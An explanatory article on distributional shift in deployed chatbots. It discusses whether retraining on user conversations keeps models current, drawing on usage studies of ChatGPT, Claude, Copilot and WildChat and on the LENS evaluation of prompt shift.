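# Distributional shift in deployed chatbots and retraining on user conversations

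## What is distributional shift, and what does it mean to retrain a chatbot on its conversations?

Distributional shift is a difference between the requests in a chatbot's training data and the requests it now receives. Developers settle most of the behaviour of a chatbot's language model before release, using text and conversations gathered up to some date. After that date, new users sign up, existing users find new uses for the chatbot, and some try to make it misbehave. One remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly on its own recent conversations, so that its training data stay close to what users currently ask. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already does this with its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, each adjusted according to users' reactions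 to the previous one.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random, but later it predicts words such as "right" or "around".

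After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model to earn higher scores. In one version, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward signal. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Both direct preference optimisation and this version of reinforcement learning are forms of preference tuning, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.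 *WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of a modern post-training recipe.

Post-training can take far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, repeats the figures for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining total. The figures are several years old and leave out the cost of paying people to write and rank answers, but they help explain why a developer who wants a new model every week would adjust the existing weights rather than start over.

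A conversation log is the stored record of users' messages, the model's replies and any ratings or later actions. Developers usually use these logs in post-training. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, note that developers often reuse logged requests for supervised fine-tuning. Cursor turns its users' reactions into a reward signal for reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers' data by default. Logs also have uses other than training. OpenAI says that when business customers choose to share data, it uses the data to identify patterns of use and measure the quality of its models, as well as for training.

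### Three ways for a model to fall out of date

A model's query distribution is how often each kind of request reaches it over a given period. The model's overall error rate depends on this mix as much as on the model. If *q*(*k*) is the share of requests of kind *k*, and *e*(*k*) is the model's error rate on that kind, then

overall error rate = sum over all kinds *k* of *q*(*k*) × *e*(*k*).

Suppose 80% of requests are of type A, where the model errs 5% of the time, and 20% are of type B, where it errs 20% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If the mix shifts to half and half, the rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The unchanged model is still as good at each type of request as it was before, but a developer who watches only the overall error rate will see it rise by more than half.

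Statisticians call it covariate shift when the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. Seegmiller and Preum classify changes in chatbot requests as covariate shift and attribute them to existing users changing their habits and new users bringing different ones.

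Covariate shift is comparatively easy to handle, because the old training examples remain correct and only their proportions are wrong. The textbook correction is to weight each example by its new frequency divided by its old one. In the case above, examples of type A would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and examples of type B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A developer can calculate these weights from a sample of recent requests, which any conversation log contains, and doesn't need answers to them. The method fails when users start sending requests of a type C that is absent from the training data, because the weight would be infinite and there are no examples to apply it to. The developer then has to add new examples of type C.

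Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same request. The textbook's examples include job titles, fashion and the criteria for diagnosing mental illness. For a chatbot, the clearest example is a fact that changes over time, such as the name of a company's chief executive. If the mix stays at 80/20 but the error rate on type A rises from 5% to 10% because some answers are out of date, the overall rate becomes 12%. That is nearly the same as under the 50/50 mix, but the fix is different. Weighting the old examples doesn't help when their answers are wrong. A log may not help much either, because it mostly contains the model's own outdated replies, unless users corrected them.

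The model itself causes the third kind of change. In the textbook's example, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and starts lending to anyone who wears them. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this effect its usual name and notation, in which D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution, D, but D(θ) changes with each new version of the model.

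Suppose a chatbot developer retrains on the 50/50 mix and cuts the error rate on type B from 20% to 15%, which lowers the overall rate from 12.5% to 10%. Users notice the improvement and bring more type B work, until it makes up 70% of requests. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%, almost back where it was, even though the model is better at B and no worse at A. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes a general pattern in which the developer retrains on the new distribution, the retrained model shifts the distribution again, and the model in use is never quite the best one for its data. Perdomo and colleagues report that practitioners often regret this "cat and mouse game".

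### Outdated facts and unfamiliar requests

Many complaints that chatbots are out of date concern facts, and web search is often a better fix for those than retraining. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, answered 23.3% of open questions about these facts correctly without web search. With search, it answered 93.5% correctly, excluding questions it declined to answer.

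Chatbots still give some stale answers when they can search the web. Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. Walters and colleagues gave Luna a prompt dated 8 August and asked whether Alex Chriss held the post. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said that he did. Across seven model configurations, answers based only on search-result snippets were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions. Search raised the accuracy of all 13 models in its main comparison, and took GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1%. The main remaining problem for the best models was conflicting pages, which misled them even after they had found the right evidence. Search therefore doesn't fully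 fix stale facts, but weekly retraining would be slower, because last week's conversations can't reflect a fact that changed this morning.

Search helps less with unfamiliar kinds of requests. Suppose many users begin to paste in whole contracts and ask for a version a teenager could follow, or start writing in a dialect that is rare in the training data. A search engine can find pages about contracts, and perhaps a style guide, but it cannot so easily supply the skill of doing the task well, which new training examples might teach.

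*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests the two cases separately, using eight ways of updating one eight-billion-parameter model. None did well on every kind of change. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, learned changed Wikipedia facts better than any other method, but it lost almost all of a large gain on financial questions when the tasks moved from finance to biology. A method that trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version finished a sequence of three unrelated tasks at or above its starting level on each. In the Wikipedia test, however, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. These rankings come from one small model and may well not carry over to larger ones. I would be more surprised if a single method suited both kinds of change.

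### Updating a chatbot without retraining it

Retraining means updating a model's weights after deployment. Much of what looks like learning in a chatbot leaves the weights unchanged and changes only the text the model receives. A developer can rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The service can store notes about a user and insert them into later chats, which chatbot makers call memory. It can also retrieve documents relevant to the question and give them to the model. Türkoğlu cites an early retrieval system that used a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It answered correctly for 70% of the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. Swapping in a different copy changed its answers without retraining the part that writes them.

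ChatGPT's settings reflect this distinction. OpenAI lists memory and "model improvement" as separate controls, and it uses temporary chats for neither. If a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that she is vegetarian and it recalls this on Tuesday, it is using memory, and the weights are the same for her as for everyone else.

Whether to change the model's weights or store information outside them depends partly on how fast the information changes. *RADE* (2026) argues that a deployed assistant should remember a user's preference tomorrow, reflect a changed policy next week and still have the abilities its developers checked last month, and that not all of this should be done by changing the weights. A stored note about one user affects only that user, and the service can delete it. A change to the weights affects every user and is hard to limit to its intended effect. It can also cause forgetting,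 the loss of earlier abilities or safeguards through training on new data.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the feedback an agent collects during its ordinary work is enough for it to learn from, even with its weights frozen. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning through text in the model's context, which it reads before answering, with updating its weights. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, including a single code repository and a single database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks when it started afresh each time, and on 49.4% when its context included records of its earlier attempts. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised this to 51.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from text, but agents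 that relied on text alone often skipped checks on the current task, which reinforcement learning partly corrected.

These conditions favour using context more than a public chatbot's conditions would. The tasks in each set shared one environment, and a program graded every attempt. A chatbot's users ask about all kinds of subjects, their conversations will not all fit in a context window, and few of them say whether the answer was right. The case for changing the weights is strongest when requests change in a way that is widespread, lasting and hard to describe in a paragraph of instructions.

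### The proposal

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) gives a clear argument for constant retraining. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers settings where no small number of a system's decisions matters much and only its average behaviour over a long period counts. When the inputs to such a system change, it may do badly for a while, but it will eventually adapt if its developers keep retraining it on the new data, and the total loss in performance while it adapts is small. His argument is about AI systems in general, but applied to a chatbot it implies that if the model is always freshly trained on last week's conversations, this week's should contain little that is new to it.

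Suppose type B grows from 20% of requests to 50% by three percentage points a week. After ten weeks, a model that nobody has updated faces a mix 30 points away from its training data. If a retrained version replaces the model every week, the gap is never more than three points. For tasks that change slowly, *Environment and Distribution Shift* similarly recommends keeping the existing weights and running a few update steps on the new data. Real conversations are also useful because, according to Jackson and colleagues, a developer can build a convincing simulation of a computer for a coding model to practise on, but not of the person using it.

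The three-point gap depends on gradual change, however. If a large group of new users arrives all at once, last week's log contains none of them, and the model will do badly for at least a week. Christiano can accept that week only because he assumes that little is at stake in it. The calculation also compares only requests and doesn't measure the quality of the answers. More examples of type B will make the model better at B only if the log contains some usable sign of which replies were good, and if training on B does not make it worse at A. The users who left those signs must also resemble next week's users, some of whom will be there because of what the model did last week.

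## How do the requests people send to chatbots change?

Requests change for at least four reasons. New users join, existing users change their habits, people try new tasks as models gain new abilities, and outside events such as tax deadlines lead many people to ask for help with the same problem. Whether retraining can keep up depends on how quickly each change happens and whether it lasts. The best evidence comes from the chatbot companies, which can see every conversation and have published summaries since 2025.

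### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each. They left out people who had opted out of training, so the sample resembles the conversations OpenAI could retrain on. They also left out under-18s, business accounts and people who weren't logged in.

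Daily messages on personal accounts grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Work messages more than tripled, but other messages grew eightfold, and the non-work share rose from 53% to 73%. The mix of topics changed too:

| Topic | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
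| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | 7% | 11% |

The rows that grew gained 19 percentage points in total, a little under 0.4 points a week. At that rate, a model retrained every week would fall at most half a point behind the current mix of topics, and one retrained every three months would fall about five points behind. But these categories are very broad, and requests may well change faster within them.

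OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly under the name Signals. The *Signals individual data* covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the balance between work and other use stayed in line with past trends in the first quarter. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in nearly every country, with rises of more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. People who mainly use a language other than English now make up more than half of active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

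Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, receives a different mix of requests than ChatGPT does. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared a sample of a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 with one from November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on the consumer site. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the sample that Chatterji and colleagues used, although the two companies define their categories differently.

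On Claude's consumer site, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations in those three months and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, and says a rise in sign-ups from about February brought in more casual users. Coding was also moving from the site to Claude Code, a coding agent that uses the model through a separate interface for developers. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that a similar move explains the fall in technical help on ChatGPT. A developer who trains one model for both a chat site and a coding agent should therefore combine the logs from both before concluding that people want less help with code.

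### New users or changed habits?

The two largest studies disagree about whether requests change mainly because new users arrive or because existing users start asking for different things. If new users cause most of the change, a developer needs examples from people who have just started using the chatbot, but if existing users are changing, their recent conversations are a good guide to what they will ask next.

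Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by when they signed up. Later groups used it less for work, but the share of use that was for work also fell within every group, and the earliest users' share stayed close to the overall share. The researchers concluded that the decline came mostly from changes in use within each group rather than from new users joining.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, reached the opposite conclusion about Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They sampled about 175,000 conversations, spread evenly over April to September 2024. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of requests, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% and more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. They then used the full histories of 11,905 users over the same six months to compare the first quarter of each person's active days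 with the last.

Individual users hardly changed. Their sentences grew 6–10% longer, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, and the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. People who became frequent users already wrote differently in their early conversations. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped short-term users by the date they first appeared, the later arrivals followed the overall trend, which suggests that newcomers drove it.

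Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured change. The mix of requests from a group can change even if each person's own mix stays the same. Suppose Ana sends eight work messages a day and two others, while Ben sends one work message and nine others. Of their combined messages, 55% are unrelated to work. If Ben starts sending three times as many messages in the same proportions, that figure rises to 72.5%. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user grew within every sign-up group, so this effect could account for part of the change they saw.

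The Copilot study is biased in the other direction. To be fairly sure of seeing people's first conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024 from both the overall sample and the individual histories. Neither therefore includes long-standing users, who would dilute the effect of newcomers on a real service. Hicke and Tomlinson also acknowledge that averages can hide people who change in opposite directions.

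New Claude users seem to differ only moderately from long-standing ones on the broadest measure. Anthropic found that people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. If a wave of sign-ups doubled the user base overnight and everyone was equally active, the personal share would rise by three points. The change would be larger in finer categories, because the tasks with the most experienced users included AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food. Some of this gap exists because people who tried Claude a year ago and gave up are missing from the data.

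### How individuals' requests develop

People can also change how they ask for the same things. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) examined 211,414 English-language requests that 18,964 users made between April 2023 and May 2024. The requests came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They separated each request into the task, any background the user supplied, any role the user assigned to the chatbot, and the remaining words. For example, if a user writes "Please summarise this article for me" and pastes in the article, the task is to summarise, the article is the background, and the remaining words are polite wording that would suit many other tasks.

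To study changes over time, Zhu and colleagues focused on 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. In their first conversation, most of these people typed a bare request or two. By the twentieth, bare requests were much rarer and more people supplied background. As people gained experience, each request also differed less in form from the same person's previous one. This trend was much weaker when the researchers shuffled each person's conversations into random order, so it reflects experience rather than some people being more repetitive than others.

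This fits the Copilot results fairly well. People seem to spend their first conversations finding a way to use a chatbot and then stick with it. Developers should be able to predict an established user's next request well from that user's log, but a new user's first few requests may be shorter and vaguer than anything they send later.

Over several years, people may change more. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their complete ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers measured how widely each person's conversations were spread across 40 topics, using Shannon diversity:

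H = −(sum over all topics of *p* × log *p*),

where *p* is the share of that person's conversations on a topic. Someone who asks about only one topic scores 0. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by the middle of 2025. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, this is like going from about 2.7 equally common topics to about 5.5.

Copilot users, by contrast, tried 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their histories than in the first. The two results are compatible if people narrow their use within a few months of joining and widen it again over years, as models improve and chatbots become more familiar. But the 300 donors are an unusual group, because Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who lost interest early. People who chat more also have more chances to raise a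 new topic. Participants increasingly took up ChatGPT's suggestions, and these may have prompted some of the widening.

OpenAI has a larger sample, 0.1% of the accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in kinds of task is weaker evidence of changing habits than it sounds, because the count includes every kind a person has ever tried. It can never fall, even if someone tried image editing once and never did it again.

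### New abilities

When a company adds an ability to its chatbot, requests can change within days. ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in spring 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues found a large spike in multimedia requests that April. The spike faded, but the share of these requests stayed well above its earlier level. After another image release in April 2026, the share reached 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI, only slightly higher than in mid-2025. A developer who treated the first few weeks after a release as typical would overestimate future image requests.

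A new model can also affect how people use an old one. Zhu and colleagues found that the wording of WildChat requests became less varied when a new version of GPT-4 arrived in late 2023. The same happened to requests sent to an older GPT-3.5 model on the same site, even though that model hadn't changed. They think people carried over habits from the new model. The new model may instead have attracted different visitors, some of whom also tried the old one.

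It is harder to tell whether better models cause the slower changes in what people ask about. Karnam and colleagues compared conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which later became ChatGPT's default. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o, while the share about health was 33% higher and the share involving role-play was nearly three times as high. But people used the two models at different times, so the comparison also reflects other changes in between, including the arrival of specialised coding tools.

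### The calendar and outside events

Until 2026, each edition of Anthropic's Economic Index drew on a single week of conversations, which was too short to show seasonal changes. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found changes much faster than the yearly trends. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If a model were trained only on Friday's conversations, the share of personal use on Saturday would be about 15 points higher than in its training data, twice the change between November and February.

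Requests also vary with the time of day and the date. People asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and asked for advice about sleep most often at around 5 a.m. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

The length of the log used for retraining matters as well as the cadence, which is how often a retrained version replaces the one in use. Cursor's five-hour updates suit programmers, who mostly do one kind of work, but five hours of a general chatbot's log could be mostly office emails or mostly recipes, depending on the time of day. Having users in different time zones would reduce some of this variation. A developer who wants frequent updates can still train each one on several weeks of conversations.

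### What public logs can show

Researchers outside chatbot companies mostly rely on public logs, whose collection methods limit what they can show about change. WildChat, one such log, contains conversations that users agreed to make public in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and applications. The latest version has about 4.8 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, which makes it the most obvious place to look for trends.

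WildChat's users are not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson found that programming made up 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's least active users, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Some trends also ran in opposite directions. For example, complex research requests fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat but rose on Copilot, though over different periods.

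Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) instead criticizes public datasets for leaning towards casual use. Both descriptions could be right, because Claude's users do far more technical work than Copilot's. WildChat's share of technical requests is somewhere between the two, and neither company could safely use it in place of its own log.

WildChat also contains large spikes in traffic from late 2024 onwards. Hicke and Tomlinson traced them to prompts that repeat the same template, for tasks such as translation, and appear to come from automated scripts using the free access. They excluded all data from September 2024 onwards. Someone who analysed the whole dataset without filtering out these prompts could mistake the output of a few scripts for a change in what the public wants.

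Following individuals through WildChat is also difficult. It identifies them by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one person may appear as several and several people may appear as one. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of its apparent users had only one conversation. Only 837 met the standard the researchers had set for their own participants, which was 100 conversations and 90 days.

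LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. They come from a website that hosted a demo of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers to the same message. The dataset is useful for studying how people test models but much less useful for tracking everyday requests, because a change in the mix of requests may come from a new model on the site or from visitors trying harder test questions.

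In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find links that people had made public to their conversations with ordinary chatbot products, and collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. They kept ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude separate because people use them for different things. They found, for example, that users went to Perplexity to look things up and to Claude for technical work.

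Keeping the platforms separate is also essential for studying change. Grok's conversations start only in December 2024, so in a combined file its arrival would look like a shift in what chatbot users want. Only ChatGPT and Grok conversations have a time for each message, and ShareChat counts individual users only for Perplexity. More seriously, people tend to share conversations that went well or were interesting. Yan and colleagues point out that routine tasks and failures are probably underrepresented, although developers would most want to learn from the failures.

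### Which changes could retraining follow?

Retraining could easily keep up with the slow trends. ChatGPT's topics changed by under 0.4 points a week, which is slow enough for monthly or even quarterly updates. The Copilot trends were faster, with look-ups and requests to find websites losing about 17 points combined in six months, but with monthly updates their share would fall by only about three points between updates. It matters little whether new or existing users cause these changes, as long as the log includes enough of both. A sudden wave of new users would still be a problem, especially if they wrote in a language that is rare in the model's training data.

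Retraining on past conversations can't prepare a chatbot for requests that use a new feature, because those conversations took place before the feature existed. But the developer chooses the release date and can collect examples from testers beforehand. Retraining on user conversations becomes more useful a month or two after release, when the novelty has worn off and the developer can see from the logs which new uses have lasted.

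When requests change on a predictable schedule, the most recent conversations are often the wrong ones to train on. A developer who retrains on conversations from the week of the tax deadline gets a model prepared for tax questions just as people stop asking them. Conversations from the previous April would have prepared the model better for that week, if someone had updated the answers for changes in tax law. Requests also change with weekends and school terms, so the training data should include examples from every part of the week and year.

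Sudden news is the hardest case. If a large bank fails one morning, customers will ask that afternoon what happens to their savings, and neither last week's log nor last year's is likely to contain many similar questions. Until the log contains enough of them, the model has to rely on web search and the skills it already has.

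## How much worse does a model do when its users' requests change?

How much a change in requests harms a model depends on how well its existing skills carry over to the new requests. Seegmiller and Preum ran the most direct test of this, called LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift). The "73% average loss" in their abstract is how often a model lost a head-to-head comparison with one trained on better-matched data, not how much of its ability it lost. For changes over time, which matter most for retraining, the model gave the worse answer only slightly more often than the better one.

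### How the experiment worked

Seegmiller and Preum started from an early version of WildChat, with a million conversations. They kept the first request and reply from each English conversation, left out toxic conversations and repeated requests, and ended up with about 479,000 pairs. They then divided these in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal blocks in date order, which they call months.
- By user, into eight groups according to when people first appeared and how many requests they sent per day.
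- By place, into nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Each test setting combines training data from one part of WildChat with test requests from another. Of the 192 settings, 64 are for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. Seegmiller and Preum used supervised fine-tuning to teach three base models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, to imitate the replies in WildChat. They trained each base model separately on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. Each training set had 10,000 examples, except those for places, which had 5,000.

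For each setting they also trained an "oracle", the same base model trained on data that match the test requests but don't include them. The two models answered the same 100 test requests, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. This gave 57,600 comparisons across all settings and base models.

The oracles for time had less of an advantage than the others because their training data had much more in common with that of the models they were compared with. When Seegmiller and Preum used requests from California to test a model trained on requests from Tokyo, the oracle had trained only on requests from California. In the time settings, the oracle trained on a random sample of all the months up to and including the test month. If the first model trained on months 0 to 3 and the test used month 7, half of the oracle's examples came from months 0 to 3 and only an eighth came from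 month 7. Developers often mix old and new conversations in this way when they retrain a model, so the time settings are the most realistic of the three.

### Measuring the shift with MAUVE

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the test requests differed from the training requests, mainly with a statistic called MAUVE. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues designed it in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare text by language models with text by people, but it works for any two collections of text. A language model first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the texts into clusters and counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Requests for haikus might form one cluster, and requests to fix Python code another.

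If *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares of the two collections in cluster *k*, a standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over all clusters *k* of *P*(*k*) × log(*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*)).

KL(*P*, *Q*) is zero when the shares are identical, but infinite if some cluster contains texts from *P* and none from *Q*. MAUVE avoids infinite values by comparing each collection with mixtures of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, for many values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, it converts KL(*P*, *R*) and KL(*Q*, *R*) into scores between 0 and 1 with the formula e^(−*c* × KL), where *c* is a constant. The pairs of scores trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The result is 1 for identical collections and close to 0 for collections with no clusters in common.

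A MAUVE of 0.54 doesn't mean that 54% of the requests match. MAUVE depends on *c* and other choices, so Pillutla and colleagues recommend using it only to compare one pair of collections with another. They also recommend a few thousand texts from each collection, because small samples make collections look more alike than they are. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000, so they may have underestimated the shifts. As a baseline, they compared pairs of random samples from the whole of WildChat, which had an average MAUVE of 0.96.

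### The results over time

| Difference between training and test requests | MAUVE | Model lost to oracle | Model beat oracle | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The rows add up to only 97% or 98%, perhaps because GPT-4o didn't always give a usable verdict. The headline figure of 73% is the average of three loss rates, 44% for time and 87% and 88% for the other two shifts. That average doesn't describe any developer's actual situation, and it hides how much lower the rate is for time.

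A loss rate also differs from a fall in accuracy. If two models answer every question correctly but one explains its answers slightly more clearly, a judge could prefer that model every time, and the other would have a loss rate of 100% without making a mistake. Two equally good models would each have lost about 41% of the comparisons over time, given how often there was no winner. The gap between losses and wins is a more useful measure, and it was about seven percentage points. It was four points for Llama and about nine for each Qwen model.

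Seven points is a small penalty for training data that were, by design, about four months out of date on average. Seegmiller and Preum report that models lost more comparisons as the delay grew. In one of their examples, a Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. But with only 100 comparisons per setting, chance alone would make the loss rate vary by about five points between settings, which is roughly how much it did vary. So delay probably has a modest effect, and the penalty for being a week out of date is likely much smaller than seven points.

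Some of the seven points may come from better training answers rather than from changes in requests. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *WildChat* that GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of the dataset's conversations and the more capable GPT-4 wrote the rest. They suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, but from January 2024 it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5. An oracle with access to later months would often have had more GPT-4 answers to imitate, and could have won for that reason even if users' requests had not changed. Seegmiller and Preum could separate the two effects by having a single model rewrite all the training answers and then repeating the experiment.

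### Why were the losses between groups so large?

The results for user groups are much harder to explain. User groups were the mildest of the three changes by MAUVE and by the three other measures of shift, yet the oracle won almost 50 times as often as it lost. Places had a far lower MAUVE than user groups, which means a larger shift, but almost the same loss rate. California and Tokyo had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons, while the average model in the time settings lost 44%.

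The oracles' design explains some of this, because the two models in each comparison had no training data in common, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on WildChat and compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The WildChat model scored 6.35 out of 10 and Vicuna scored 6.13 on MT-bench, a set of test questions graded by GPT-4. The questions came from neither group of users, so the comparison doesn't test how much it helps to train a model on the population it is tested on. But it suggests that small models can learn to follow instructions from one population and apply the skill elsewhere, which Seegmiller and Preum's results seem to contradict.

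Differences in the quality of the training answers can't explain the losses between groups. If GPT-4 had written more of the answers for late arrivals, for example, the model trained on those answers should have done well on early arrivals' requests too. But Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions, and models almost never won on requests from a group they weren't trained on.

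Templates probably contributed, because Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats but not requests that repeat the same long instructions with a different subject each time. A template that asks a chatbot to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, went viral in 2023. Hicke and Tomlinson counted 145,547 uses of it in the largest version of WildChat, and found that it was the only one of the ten most common templates whose use wasn't concentrated in the traffic spikes after September 2024. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, also reports that a large percentage of WildChat conversations were Midjourney requests. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) treats these requests as an outside event and excludes them, which removed 4,335 of about 27,000 transcripts.

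An oracle trained on hundreds of uses of a template can give exactly the kind of answer the template calls for. This benefit of matched data is real but narrow, and it can't explain the whole result. Suppose the oracle won every comparison on templated requests and the two models were equally good on all others. The mismatched model won 2% of all comparisons, so the oracle would also have won about 2% on requests without a template. Its remaining wins, 85% of all comparisons, would have to come from templated requests. But Hicke and Tomlinson classed only 39% of the largest version of WildChat as templated, including the later spikes.

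A few prolific users may have had a similar effect on the results for places in LENS, so the differences between places may partly reflect those users' interests. Among the few example requests that Seegmiller and Preum print, both from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. A broad sample of each state would be unlikely to produce such similar requests, so one or two people may well have written them. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 internet addresses from the largest version of WildChat because they had unusually many conversations or showed signs of shared use. These addresses accounted for about a fifth of all conversations.

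The judge could also have been biased. Language models that compare two answers sometimes favour one because of its position. Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o not to do this, but they don't report swapping the order of the answers to check. If the oracle's answer was always in the favoured position, the bias could explain the entire seven-point gap over time. It probably can't explain a gap of 85 points, because the same judge would have shown the same bias in the time settings.

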